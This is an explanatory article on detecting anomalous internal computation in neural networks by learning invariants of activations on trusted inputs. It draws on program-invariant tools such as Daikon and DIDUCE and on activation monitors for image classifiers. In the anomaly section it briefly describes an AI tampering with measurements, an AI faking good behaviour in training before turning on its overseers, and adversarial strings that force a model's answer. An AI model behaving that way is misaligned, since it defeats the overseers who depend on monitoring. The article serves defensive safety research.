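# Learning invariants of a model's trusted computation to flag anomalous internal behaviour

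## Invariants, activations and trusted inputs

Invariant-based monitoring is a method for detecting when a neural network processes an input in an unfamiliar way. Users first run the network on inputs where they trust its behaviour and record numbers it computes internally. Software then searches these records for invariants, which are properties that held every time, such as a particular number never exceeding 3. If a later input breaks enough of these invariants, the monitor raises an alarm, even if the network's answer looks fine.

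The method combines dynamic invariant detection with anomaly detection. Software engineers developed dynamic invariant detection to recover a program's unwritten rules by watching it run, and Daikon is the best-known tool for this. Anomaly detection is the statistical practice of recording what is normal and treating departures from it as suspicious. In AI safety, the combination falls under mechanistic anomaly detection, a wider research programme that aims to flag outputs that a model produced by a different internal process than the one it normally uses.

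Developers mostly monitor AI agents from outside, by having a second model read an agent's actions and written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening. For example, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Unwritten reasoning still has to happen inside the network, and in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* AISI listed internal activations among four places where overseers can look. However, it judged that emerging methods are not yet mature enough to make up for what the established ones stand to lose.

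### Invariants in ordinary programs

An invariant is a property that holds at a certain point in a program every time the program gets there. Here are two lines from an invented program that pays money out of an account:

```
balance = balance - amount
assert balance >= 0
```

The first line subtracts the withdrawal. The second states the invariant that the balance is zero or more after a withdrawal. The word `assert` makes the computer check this claim whenever it reaches that line and stop the program if the claim is false. The rest of the program should keep the claim true by refusing any withdrawal larger than the balance.

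Runtime verification checks stated properties while a system runs. It covers only the runs that actually happen, whereas a mathematical proof covers every possible run. It also needs someone to state the properties first, and usually nobody has. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, say this is because formal specifications (precise statements of what a program should do) are tedious and difficult to write. Their system instead runs the program, observes the values it computes, and reports the properties that held throughout.

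Properties found this way are called likely invariants because they are only guaranteed to hold on the runs that the tool observed. Suppose the tests of the banking program make a hundred withdrawals, the largest of which is 500. The tool will report `balance >= 0`, which the programmer intended. It may also report `amount <= 500`, which only describes the tests and would fail if a customer withdrew 600. The tool can't distinguish the two kinds of property from these runs because both hold in all of them.

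*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) counts a candidate property as having held if the program evaluated it at least once and it was never false. One failure falsifies it. A property attached to a line that no test reached has not been checked, so the paper puts it in a separate class, "never executed". The paper uses "false positive" for a property that held on the given runs but does not hold in general. People who build monitors use the same phrase for an alarm on a harmless input, so it is safer to call the accidental property a "spurious invariant" and the mistaken alarm a "false alarm".

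Software engineers have already used broken invariants as warnings, and monitoring a neural network applies the same method to a more unusual kind of program. Ernst and colleagues cite several projects that inferred invariants from training runs, compared them with actual runs, and reported the mismatches to a person as probable bugs.

### What there is to record in a neural network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which the next layer takes in. In a simple layer, every number in the new list comes from a formula of this form:

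a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers. The weights, w, set how much each of them counts, b is a constant, and f is a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is the unit that carries out one such calculation, and the result, a, is its activation. "Activation" can also mean the vector of results from a whole layer. A forward pass is one complete run through all the layers, from input to output.

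A model's weights stay the same across inputs, while its activations change. The weights are a bit like a program's source code, and the activations are like the values its variables take during one run. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of activations for every token at every layer. With 50 layers and 5,000 numbers per vector, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 250 million activations in a single forward pass.

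Ordinary programs often lack a written specification because nobody took the time to write one. For a neural network, it is hard to see what anyone would write. Training adjusted the weights in small steps until the outputs scored well. The developers used examples and ratings to specify what they wanted from the outputs, but no document describes what the seventh neuron in layer 12 should do. If a tool reports that this neuron always stays below 3.1, no programmer can confirm that this was intended, as the author of the banking program could with `balance >= 0`.

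A few properties do hold by construction. If f replaces negative numbers with zero, then a ≥ 0 on every input. This would be a good invariant in software engineering, but it is useless for a monitor because even the inputs the monitor is meant to catch satisfy it. Monitoring needs properties that hold throughout normal operation but could fail outside it. Arvan and colleagues count it as a mistake when their tool reports a property that does not hold in general, whereas a monitor depends on such properties, provided that the runs that break them are the bad ones.

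### Five steps, and one neuron

In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner describes a detection task that involves a model, trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be "normal", and untrusted inputs that the detector must sort into normal and anomalous. The detector has no labelled examples of anomalies. If it did, the task would be ordinary supervised learning, where a program learns a distinction from labelled examples of both kinds.

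Suppose a company uses a model to approve or refuse expense claims. The model should approve a claim if the amount is within the employee's limit. The pipeline then runs as follows.

1. Choose what to record. The company's engineers pick neuron 7 in layer 12, and record its activation at the last token of each claim, just before the model gives its decision. (A real monitor would record thousands of neurons.)

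2. Run the trusted set. Staff have gone through 1,000 past claims by hand and are satisfied with how the model dealt with them. The engineers run the model on all of these and get 1,000 numbers for neuron 7. The smallest is 0.8 and the largest 3.1.

3. Keep the properties that held. Software tests a list of candidate properties against the 1,000 runs. "Neuron 7 stays below 2.5" fails on 41 of them. "Neuron 7 is higher than neuron 8" survives sixteen claims and fails on the seventeenth. "Neuron 7 lies between 0.8 and 3.1" holds on every one, so it becomes a likely invariant.

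4. Set an alarm rule. A new claim might well give 3.2 for no interesting reason, and the engineers do not want to hear about it. They allow a margin of 0.3 on each side, so that the alarm sounds only below 0.5 or above 3.4. With thousands of neurons they might instead count how many invariants a run breaks, and sound the alarm above some number.

5. Check new runs. The first new claim gives 1.9, which is within the range. The second gives 3.2. That is a violation, since the invariant has failed, but it lies within the margin and there is no alarm. The third gives 0.0. The alarm sounds, and the claim goes to a person before any money moves.

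The method depends heavily on what "trusted" means in step 2. The staff in this example checked only the model's decisions, because they had no way to check the computation behind them. If the model had processed some of the 1,000 claims improperly but happened to reach the right answer, the activations from those claims were recorded as normal, and the range in step 3 widened to include them. A trusted set has to be one on which both the internal processing and the output are normal, but in practice people mostly infer normal processing from normal output.

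### Unusual inputs, outputs and processes

The third claim, which gave 0.0, was for an 80-euro taxi ride by an employee whose limit is 100 euros. The model correctly approved it. The trusted set contained dozens of taxi rides at about that price. It did not contain the employee's name, but that is also true of many claims that arrive each week.

This claim differed from the others in how the model came to approve it. Suppose neuron 7 helps compare the amount with the limit, and the training data included hundreds of approved claims from this employee. The model has learned a shortcut and approves anything under that name. The comparison played no part in the decision, so the neuron stayed at zero. Neither an input filter nor an output check would find anything odd, because only the process is unusual. This matters because the same shortcut would also approve a claim for 9,000 euros.

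The other two kinds of oddity can also occur alone. The input is unusual if someone submits the first claim in Welsh that the company has received, but the model still compares the amount with the limit as it always does and approves the claim. The output is unusual if a claim for 101 euros comes in against a limit of 100, at a company where people almost never overspend. Refusals are rare there, but the model reaches this one through its usual comparison, and it is correct.

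Real cases are usually more ambiguous. A reader of Jenner's post suggested testing detectors with a known type of attack, in which a search procedure finds a string of text that makes a language model answer "170" to any sum. If that string is placed next to a sum whose true answer is 170, the model gives the same output as it would for the sum alone, presumably through a different mechanism. Jenner agreed that such prompts should be detectable, but pointed out that when the forced answer is also the correct one, it is hard to know to what extent the anomalous mechanism is active. The input is also visibly strange, so a detector could succeed by noticing only the strange text.

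That last problem affects activation monitoring in general. Activations depend on the input, and an unusual input tends to produce unusual activations whether or not the model processes it differently. The Welsh claim might push neuron 7 up to 4.0 and set off the alarm even though the comparison runs as it should. Deciding which departures count would require a definition of "different process". Jenner concedes that no generally accepted definition exists and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. For now, researchers work from cases where most people's intuitions agree. Jenner's two central cases are an AI that tampers with measurements so that a bad situation looks good, and an AI that performs well during training for its own ends and turns on its overseers once it is able to win.

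### Counting hits and false alarms

To find out how well a monitor works, researchers try it on inputs whose status they know. Say the company assembles 1,000 claims that the model handles acceptably, which are the benign inputs, and 50 on which it uses the shortcut. The monitor gives these invented results:

| | Benign inputs | Anomalous inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 20 | 40 |
| No alarm | 980 | 10 |
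| Total | 1,000 | 50 |

The false alarm rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of benign inputs that set off the alarm, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of anomalous inputs that set it off, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Each rate uses a single column of the table, so neither changes if the number of anomalous claims in the test doubles.

Both change with the alarm rule. Widening the margin around neuron 7 reduces false alarms, but the monitor also misses more of the shortcuts. Most detectors produce a score for each input, such as the number of invariants it broke, and the alarm rule is a threshold on that score. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen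 normal one, with ties counting as half. If three normal inputs break 2, 5 and 9 invariants and two anomalous ones break 7 and 30, the anomalous input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. If one benign input in ten scores above every anomalous input, and the other nine score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.9. But any threshold low enough to catch a single anomaly also flags at least a tenth of all benign inputs, so a company that can review only 1% of its benign claims would catch no anomalies.

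## How invariants are inferred from program runs

In the expense-claims pipeline, software tested candidate properties against 1,000 runs and kept the ones that held. Daikon does the same for ordinary programs, where a reader can check by hand whether an invariant makes sense. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) described the prototype. Developers still maintain Daikon, and its repository lists a release from June 2025.

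### Summing an array

This function adds up an array `b` (a list of numbers) of length `n`:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + b[i]
    i = i + 1
return total
```

Daikon starts by instrumenting the program, which means adding code that writes out the values of variables at chosen program points. These points are the entry and exit of each function and, optionally, the start of each pass through a loop. Programmers then run the instrumented program on a test suite, a collection of inputs that they keep for checking that the program works. Every time the program reaches one of the points, it writes out a sample, which consists of the values of all the variables available there. Three tests might give these samples at the exit:

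| Run | b | n | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, −1, 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 5, 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 1, 0, −6, 3 | 4 | −2 |

Daikon also adds derived variables, which are expressions that may matter even though they appear nowhere in the code, such as the length of the array, `size(b)`, or the sum of its elements, `sum(b)`.

Daikon then generates candidate invariants from templates, which are statements with gaps for variables, such as "x is constant", "x lies between two limits", "x < y" or "y = ax + c". The version that Ernst and colleagues described in 2007 had 75 templates and 25 kinds of derived variable. Daikon puts every variable, pair and triple into every template that fits, and treats each resulting candidate as true until a sample contradicts it. Some templates contain unknown constants, which Daikon works out from the first few samples. For example, two samples are enough to fix a and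 c in y = ax + c, and every later sample tests the equation.

Here is what happens to six of the candidates:

| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| n = 3 | Fails on run 2 |
| total > n | Fails on run 3 |
| total = a·n + c | Runs 1 and 2 give total = 3n + 1, which fails on run 3 |
| n = size(b) | Holds |
| total = sum(b) | Holds |
| 2 ≤ n ≤ 4 | Holds |

Other candidates also survive, including total ≥ sum(b). Daikon leaves that one out of its report because it follows from total = sum(b).

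Of the three properties left in the table, total = sum(b) describes the function's purpose. The range 2 ≤ n ≤ 4 holds only because the tests used such small arrays, and an array of five numbers would violate it. Whether n = size(b) is essential depends on what the programmer wants. It is essential if the function should always sum the whole array. But the same code could also sum the first n elements of a longer array, in which case n = size(b) would hold only because of the tests chosen.

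Ernst and colleagues ran the 2001 prototype of Daikon on a version of this function from David Gries's textbook *The Science of Programming*, which gives formal specifications for its programs. Daikon recovered every invariant given in two chapters of the book, and it also found n = size(b), which Gries left out. The tests were 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements, with each element between −100 and 100, so Daikon also reported that n lies between 7 and 13. When the researchers instead drew the lengths and elements from exponential distributions with the same averages, the properties specific to the first test suite disappeared, and the output almost exactly matched Gries's invariants.

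### Ruling out coincidence

A property that holds in every sample has little support if there are only three. Daikon therefore estimates how likely the property would be to hold by chance, and reports it only if that probability is low.

For the ordering a < b, Daikon assumes that chance alone would satisfy the relation half of the time. The probability that it holds on all of m samples is then 1/2^m. Daikon's user manual defines the confidence in the invariant as

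confidence = 1 − 1/2^m

and gives a default limit of 0.99. Three samples yield 0.875, so Daikon would not print the invariant. Seven yield 0.992, which is enough. A single counterexample sets the confidence to zero however many samples agree.

The 2001 paper works through a different template, x ≠ 0. Suppose the observed values of x fall in a range that contains r whole numbers, including zero, but x is never zero. If all r values are equally likely, one sample misses zero with probability 1 − 1/r, and m samples all miss it with probability

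(1 − 1/r)^m

With r = 10, this falls below 1% after 44 samples. With r = 201, the number of whole numbers from −100 to 100, it takes 924 samples, because a variable with many possible values can easily go a long time without being zero.

Ranges need another rule, since any finite set of numbers has a smallest and a largest value. Ernst and colleagues had Daikon report a limit in two situations: when values near the edge are about as common as the others and then stop abruptly, or when the extreme value itself is unusually common, as if values beyond it had been clipped. A neuron whose activation never happened to exceed 3.1 might meet neither condition, in which case Daikon would report no upper limit.

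The test only filters which invariants the tool prints. It compares the samples with an assumed random distribution and uses no information about inputs outside the test suite, so a confidence of 0.99 does not mean that the invariant has a 99% chance of holding on future inputs. In the array example, a large enough test suite would make the range from 7 to 13 look very well supported, because the researchers did stop at 13. Ernst and colleagues used a limit of 1% in their demonstration but recommended a much stricter one for real work, because a tool that checks millions of candidates at 1% could report thousands of coincidences.

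Repeated values can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a program sets a = 1 and b = 2 once, then goes around a loop seven times without changing either. Daikon would count seven samples with a < b and compute a confidence of 0.992, though there was only one real observation. In the array experiment, the 100 runs passed the start of the loop 1,107 times, and the prototype counted the same array again on each pass. It therefore reported an upper limit on the array's elements at the start of the loop but not at the function's entry, even though the arrays were the same at both points. The remedy was to record whether the program had assigned a variable since the last sample, and to count an unchanged value only once.

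### Millions of candidates

A program point with v variables has v(v − 1)/2 pairs and v(v − 1)(v − 2)/6 triples of variables. In a 563-line text-replacement program, Ernst and colleagues counted an average of 71 variables per program point, 65 of them derived. That makes 2,485 pairs and 57,155 triples, and each can fill several invariant templates.

Most candidates are false, however, and fail within a few samples. The 2001 paper gives the running time as roughly proportional to

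(v³ × f + k × m) × p

where f is the short time it takes to falsify a candidate, k the number of candidates that turn out to be true, m the size of the test suite and p the number of program points. The v³ term looks alarming, but Daikon pays it only for the brief period in which the false candidates fail. Only the true ones, which are few, need checking on every sample. In the researchers' measurements, doubling the number of variables made the analysis take about 2.5 times as long.

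Memory was a bigger problem because the prototype stored every sample, and it ran out at one program point after 3,500 test inputs. According to Daikon's developer manual (2024), current versions create the candidates first, then test them against one sample at a time and discard any that fail. For each remaining candidate, the tool stores very little, such as the smallest and largest values so far for a range, so it doesn't need to keep the samples.

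Daikon also avoids creating candidates whose truth follows from others. If x > y has held so far, x ≥ y must have held too, so Daikon doesn't check it. If a later sample has x = y, that falsifies x > y, and Daikon starts checking x ≥ y. It doesn't need to go back to earlier samples, because they all satisfied the stronger property. Similarly, if ten variables have always been equal, Daikon checks only one of them. This also replaces 45 separate statements that one variable equals another. Ernst and colleagues reported in 2007 that these methods together cut the number of invariants needing checks by 99%.

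Some true properties are not worth checking. A program might store the current temperature in `temp` and the seconds since 1970 in `time`. The property `temp < time` will always hold, but it is of no use to programmers. Daikon can skip such comparisons if it has information about which variables can meaningfully be compared.

### From documentation to alarms

Ernst and colleagues originally intended Daikon's output for programmers to read. In an experiment in their 2001 paper, they gave it to two programmers who were adding a feature to the text-replacement program, which had no comments or documentation. At one point in the code, the programmers expected one index always to be smaller than another, but Daikon reported only that it was smaller or equal. The programmers looked up the runs in which the two were equal and found that an index had gone past the end of a 100-element array. Apparently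 nobody had noticed this bug when running the program's 5,542 test cases.

The programmers caught it because they had an expectation to compare with the output and were willing to read dozens of invariants per program point. Automatic monitors such as DIDUCE, a tool for Java programs, need neither. DIDUCE learns invariants as a program runs and prints a message when one fails. Hangal and Lam (2002) described it in *Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection* and tried it on four programs.

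DIDUCE has two modes. In training mode it relaxes each broken invariant silently to admit the new value. In checking mode it does the same but also reports the violation. To keep this fast, it uses a single kind of invariant, which records which binary digits of a value have ever changed. For each expression it stores the first value, V, and a mask, M, with a 1 for every digit that has stayed constant. A new value W is a violation if

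(W ⊕ V) ∧ M ≠ 0

Here ⊕ marks the digits in which two numbers differ, and ∧ keeps the digits that are 1 in both. So W differs from V in at least one digit that had never changed before. DIDUCE then sets the corresponding digits of M to 0.

For example, one of the four programs was a simulator that engineers at Sun Microsystems were using to compare designs for computer memory. Each slot in a simulated cache had a status of 0 (binary 00) for empty, 1 (01) for occupied or 2 (10) for pending. If the first status is 00, the last two digits of M start as 11. The first occupied slot, 01, differs from 00 in the last digit, so M becomes 10 and DIDUCE accepts both 0 and 1 from then on. The first pending slot, 10, differs in the other digit, which causes a violation and changes M to 00. DIDUCE then also accepts 3, a value that never occurred. The invariant is therefore quite coarse, but it needs only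 two stored numbers and a few simple operations.

That last violation exposed a real bug. At this point in the code, the simulator was looking for a slot to reuse and accepted only status 0, when it should have accepted status 2 as well. Pending slots were so rare there that the first one appeared only after almost an hour of normal running. The engineers already considered the simulator stable and were basing design decisions on its results.

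DIDUCE also ranks its warnings by how much each violation lowers the invariant's confidence. Confidence is the number of times the program has evaluated an expression, divided by the number of values that the invariant accepts. If the simulator had read the status four million times, going from two accepted values to four would lower the confidence from 2 million to 1 million. A large drop means that the program has just broken a long-standing pattern. The actual drop for the cache bug was more than a million, the largest in that run.

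Across the whole simulator, DIDUCE revealed two unknown bugs and helped explain three known ones. In the run that exposed the cache bug, it reported 710 violations, not counting messages about code that ran for the first time. Forty of these had a confidence drop above 100, and only the cache bug was an actual error. Many violations came early, while DIDUCE was still learning what was normal, and the programmer found several of the harmless ones informative. Reports of rare cases may be welcome to an engineer debugging a simulator, but they would be disruptive if each one required someone to stop a payment.

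The noise also hid a warning about a bug. In another part of the simulator, DIDUCE had learned that simulated time only moves forward, and it warned when time went backwards. The warning came early in the run, and nobody noticed it. The programmers later found the bug by other means.

In the other three programs, people already knew that something was wrong and used DIDUCE to find the cause:

- An email tool crashed on one particular mailbox. A character that had always been a space or a closing bracket was suddenly a line break. The fault lay in a mail server on a different machine, which DIDUCE was not monitoring.
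- A Java library for encrypted connections failed intermittently. A call that reads incoming data had returned 74 bytes on every training run and returned a different number on the failing one. A programmer had already spent two days on the problem.
- A Java virtual machine (a program that runs other Java programs) lost count of the files in an archive. A function that had always returned an empty result returned something else when it met a duplicate file name.

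No specification required the number 74. It was the length of the header in the version of the protocol that the training runs used, so the invariant does not hold in general. However, the original programmer had overlooked that the call may return fewer bytes than the program asks for, and the invariant's failure led directly to this bug.

These results are encouraging, but they come from case studies by the tool's own developers on programs they happened to come across. Only the simulator case study tested whether DIDUCE could reveal errors that nobody was looking for. The tool also slowed the programs by a factor of 6 to 20, even with the simulator's work split across ten machines. DIDUCE relaxes an invariant once it is broken, which would be dangerous in a safety monitor because a bad behaviour would trigger a warning only the first time. Other researchers have since used inferred invariants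 to prevent attacks on the Firefox web browser, according to *DIG*, a paper on a later invariant generator.

### What carries over to neural networks

The basic procedure works on any source of numbers, including activations. Activations can also be checked incrementally, since tracking a neuron's range requires storing only two numbers, however large the trusted set is. The warning about repeated values applies too, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. A text of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 activations for one neuron, but these samples are far from independent.

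The number of candidates is harder to manage. A layer with 5,000 activations has about 12.5 million pairs and 20.8 billion triples, compared with 2,485 and 57,155 in the text-replacement program. Daikon's shortcuts would help much less here, because they rely on variables that are constant or exactly equal and on strict logical implications. Two neurons may rise and fall together almost perfectly but differ in the fourth decimal place on every input. Under Daikon's rules, the first such difference would falsify the claim that they are equal. An invariant between activations therefore usually needs a tolerance, which someone has to choose. Activations are also normally floating-point values, the format in which computers store numbers with fractional parts. DIDUCE ignores these values by default because Hangal and Lam found that its invariants on them tended not to be meaningful.

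Variable names let a programmer discard temp < time at once, or recognise a function's purpose from total = sum(b). Neurons also lack names, so nobody can sort the relations between them in this way. Programs take different paths on different inputs, and DIDUCE's messages about newly executed code helped to explain one of the simulator's bugs. A simple network evaluates the same formulas in the same order every time, so there is no new code to report. The closest equivalent is a neuron that becomes active after always being zero.

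The templates may be the weakest part of the analogy. Ernst and colleagues chose theirs from experience writing and specifying programs, and this type of detector can find only invariants that its templates can express. Arvan and colleagues try to remove that limit for ordinary code with a template-free method. For networks, there is no comparable experience of which relations training tends to produce. A monitor that checks only the range of each neuron will miss a change in how neurons vary together if every neuron stays within its range.

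## Invariants within a single layer

Suppose a monitor records two neurons in the same layer, A and B, on six trusted inputs:

| Trusted input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

A new input then gives A = 2 and B = 5. Each value has occurred on a trusted input (A was 2 on the second and B was 5 on the fourth), but the combination is new. On the trusted inputs the two neurons rose and fell together and never differed by more than 1, whereas here they differ by 3.

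Whether a monitor flags this input depends on the form of its invariants. Researchers have tried forms ranging from loose ones that store a few numbers per layer to strict ones that describe how all the neurons vary together. Most come from work on image classifiers, where the aim was to detect unfamiliar images rather than unfamiliar processing.

### Ranges and quantiles

A range invariant stores the smallest and largest trusted value of each neuron. A layer of 5,000 neurons requires 10,000 stored numbers, and checking a new input takes 10,000 comparisons, which is negligible next to the forward pass. In the example, both neurons range from 1 to 6, so the new input passes.

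Together, the ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. Here the box is a square, and all the trusted points lie near one of its diagonals. The range check also accepts points in the two empty corners.

A monitor can store even less if it summarises the whole layer. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, did this for image networks to catch errors caused by corrupted images and flipped bits in computer memory. They added up the activations in each channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same visual pattern in different parts of the image. They then recorded 11 quantiles of these sums: the smallest sum, the value that 10% of the sums fall below, and so on up to the largest. For each quantile, the monitor stores the lowest and highest values from fault-free runs, so it needs 22 numbers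 per layer, however large the layer is.

A flipped bit typically makes a few activations enormous, which moves the top quantile. Image noise shifts many activations slightly, which can move the middle quantiles even if every neuron stays within its own range. With all quantiles in use, at least 96% of the alarms were correct (precision), and the monitor caught at least 98% of the errors (recall). Two to four quantiles from two or three layers preserved most of this performance. Monitoring only these added 0.3% to 1.6% to the running time of object-detection networks, but 54% to that of one small classifier.

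However, these figures don't show how well quantile invariants work on their own, because Geissler and colleagues fed the quantiles to a decision tree that they had trained on examples of the same kinds of fault it had to detect. Faulty runs also outnumbered clean ones by about two to one in the data, and precision would be lower where faults are rare. Finally, quantiles don't record which channel produced which value, so they stay the same if two channels swap values.

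### Boxes around clusters

Using several small boxes can remove the empty corners. The trusted points in the example fall into two groups, inputs 1 to 3 and inputs 4 to 6. A box around the first group covers values from 1 to 3 for both neurons, and a box around the second covers values from 4 to 6. The new input (2, 5) is in neither box, so the monitor flags it. But the point (3.5, 3.5), the exact average of the trusted set, is also outside both boxes. Six points are too few to show whether the gap between the groups is meaningful.

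Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built monitors of this kind for image classifiers. For each class, they took the training images that the network had classified correctly, grouped their activations with a standard clustering algorithm, and drew a box around each group. The monitor accepts the network's prediction for a new image if the image's activations lie in any of the predicted class's boxes. An image whose activations lie in a box for the digit 3 can therefore still cause an alarm if the network classifies it as a 7.

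Each box stores two numbers per neuron. Clustering 60,000 handwritten digits took under three minutes on a laptop, and checking a new image took less than a millisecond. The researchers trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then tested them on all the classes to simulate novelty. The monitor caught many of the images from unknown classes, but it can't catch a novel image whose activations fall inside a box for the predicted class. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another detector in parallel to catch these.

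They also tried octagons, a stricter shape that limits the sum and difference of each pair of neurons as well. In the example, A − B stays between −1 and 1 on the trusted inputs, so an octagon would exclude (2, 5) without any clustering. However, storage and checking time grow with the square of the number of neurons. On the digits, boxes in four layers caught more novel images than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The comparison favours boxes because they covered more layers, but it also shows that the computing time they save can be used to monitor those extra layers.

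The number of clusters matters a great deal. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) proposes a way to measure how much empty space the clustering removes. It divides each neuron's overall range into as many equal intervals as there are data points, which cuts the large box into cells, and estimates what share of the cells the small boxes touch. With six points and two neurons, there are 36 cells. The two small boxes touch nine each, so the coverage is 50%. If 20 neurons all behaved like A and B, each small box would span half of every range, and together they would touch only about 0.0002% of the cells. A single large box is therefore almost entirely empty in a layer of realistic size.

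When Wu and colleagues tested a digit classifier on pictures of clothing, coarse boxes gave very few false alarms but missed many of these pictures. Boxes around smaller clusters caught more of them, but if each cluster contains one training image, the monitor accepts only the training images. The researchers also drew boxes around activations from misclassified images, and had the monitor output "uncertain" if an input fell into both a correct and an incorrect box. This helps find boxes that are too coarse, but it requires examples of the network's errors.

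Both of these monitors only check whether an input lies inside a box, so one neuron that is slightly out of range can cause an alarm. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many recorded quantities fall outside their limits. The score for a class is the lowest count among that class's boxes. If the network's prediction is uncertain, the method averages the scores for the possible classes, weighted by the network's probabilities.

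### On/off patterns

Boxes limit each neuron separately, so they can't directly express that two neurons are never active together. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records which neurons are active together by reducing each activation to one bit, 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. For each class, the monitor stores the bit patterns from correctly classified training images. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor checks whether the image's pattern is among those stored for that class.

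Suppose exactly one of neurons C and D is active on each trusted input, so the stored patterns are 10 and 01. An input that activates both gives 11, which is a violation even if both values are within their ranges. But in the example with A and B, both neurons are positive on every trusted input, so the only stored pattern is 11. (2, 5) also gives 11, so it passes.

Exact matching is too strict in practice. A layer of 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.1 trillion, and harmless images often produce new ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore also accept patterns within a set Hamming distance (the number of differing bits) of a stored one. With a tolerance of 2, they accept 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns for each stored pattern, including the pattern itself.

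They measured how often the monitor flagged images of handwritten digits, and how many of the flagged images the network had misclassified. The last column below is calculated from those two figures and the network's error rate of 1.19%.

| Tolerance | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
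| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

A tolerance of 2 makes each alarm more informative, but the monitor then misses most of the errors. The monitor worked better on traffic signs, where Cheng and colleagues applied it only to the stop sign. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 cut the share of images it flagged from a third to 4.6%, and just over half of the images flagged at 3 were errors.

The main drawback is the memory needed to store the patterns. Cheng and colleagues used binary decision diagrams, which are like flow charts that test one bit at a time and share branches where possible. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per neuron, but the diagrams can become very large, and the practical limit is around 200 neurons. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. According to the survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), later researchers dropped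 the diagrams and compared the strings of bits directly. A computer can do this quickly by applying the ⊕ operation that DIDUCE uses and counting the bits that differ.

On/off patterns ignore the size of an activation. If A and B both jumped to 600, the pattern would still be 11. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), Cheng used several bits per neuron to record which interval its activation falls into. In the example, one bit per neuron would be enough if it marked values above 3.5 instead of above zero. The trusted patterns would then be low-low and high-high, and the new input would be low-high. But a Hamming tolerance of 1 would again accept the new input, because low-high differs from low-low in only one bit.

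The dividing line must also sit away from zero in many language models, because their vectors often contain numbers that are rarely exactly zero and have no natural "off" state.

### A Gaussian model of the layer

The methods so far accept or reject regions of the activation space. A Gaussian model instead describes how the trusted activations spread around their average, and scores each new activation vector h by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

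D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the vector of trusted averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal contains the variance of each neuron, and its other entries record how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. For A and B,

μ = (3.5, 3.5), Σ = [[3.5, 3.1], [3.1, 3.5]]

The large value of 3.1 reflects that the neurons rise and fall together. With two neurons of equal variance, the formula simplifies to

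D² = (A + B − 7)² / 13.2 + (A − B)² / 0.8

The first term measures movement along the diagonal where the trusted points lie. The points vary a lot in this direction, so the formula divides by a large number. The second term measures the difference between the neurons' activations. This hardly varied across the trusted points, so even a small difference counts heavily.

For the new input, (2, 5), A + B is 7 and the first term is zero. The second term is (−3)² / 0.8 = 11.25, so D² = 11.25. The highest score among the trusted inputs is 1.89, for (1, 1) and (6, 6), even though those two points are further from the average than (2, 5) in ordinary distance.

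If activations really followed a Gaussian distribution with this μ and Σ, only 1% of normal inputs would score above 9.21. With that as the threshold, the results are:

| Check | Trusted inputs | New input (2, 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Both neurons from 1 to 6 | 2 and 5 | Passes |
| On/off | Always 11 | 11 | Passes |
| Mahalanobis | D² at most 1.89 | D² = 11.25 | Fails |

(A real monitor would need far more than six inputs to estimate Σ well enough for such a threshold.)

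The Mahalanobis check is more lenient than the range check in some cases. The point (7, 7) violates both ranges, but its D² is only 3.7 because it continues the trend of the trusted points. The Gaussian model can also be wrong about the middle of the data. It gives (3.5, 3.5) a score of zero, the most normal score possible, although no trusted input came very close to that point. If the two groups of trusted points are really separated by a forbidden zone, the Gaussian model misses an input in that zone, while the cluster boxes catch it.

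For a layer of 5,000 neurons, the model stores about 12.5 million numbers, and each check takes about 25 million multiplications. That is over a thousand times as much as the range check needs, but little compared with running a large language model.

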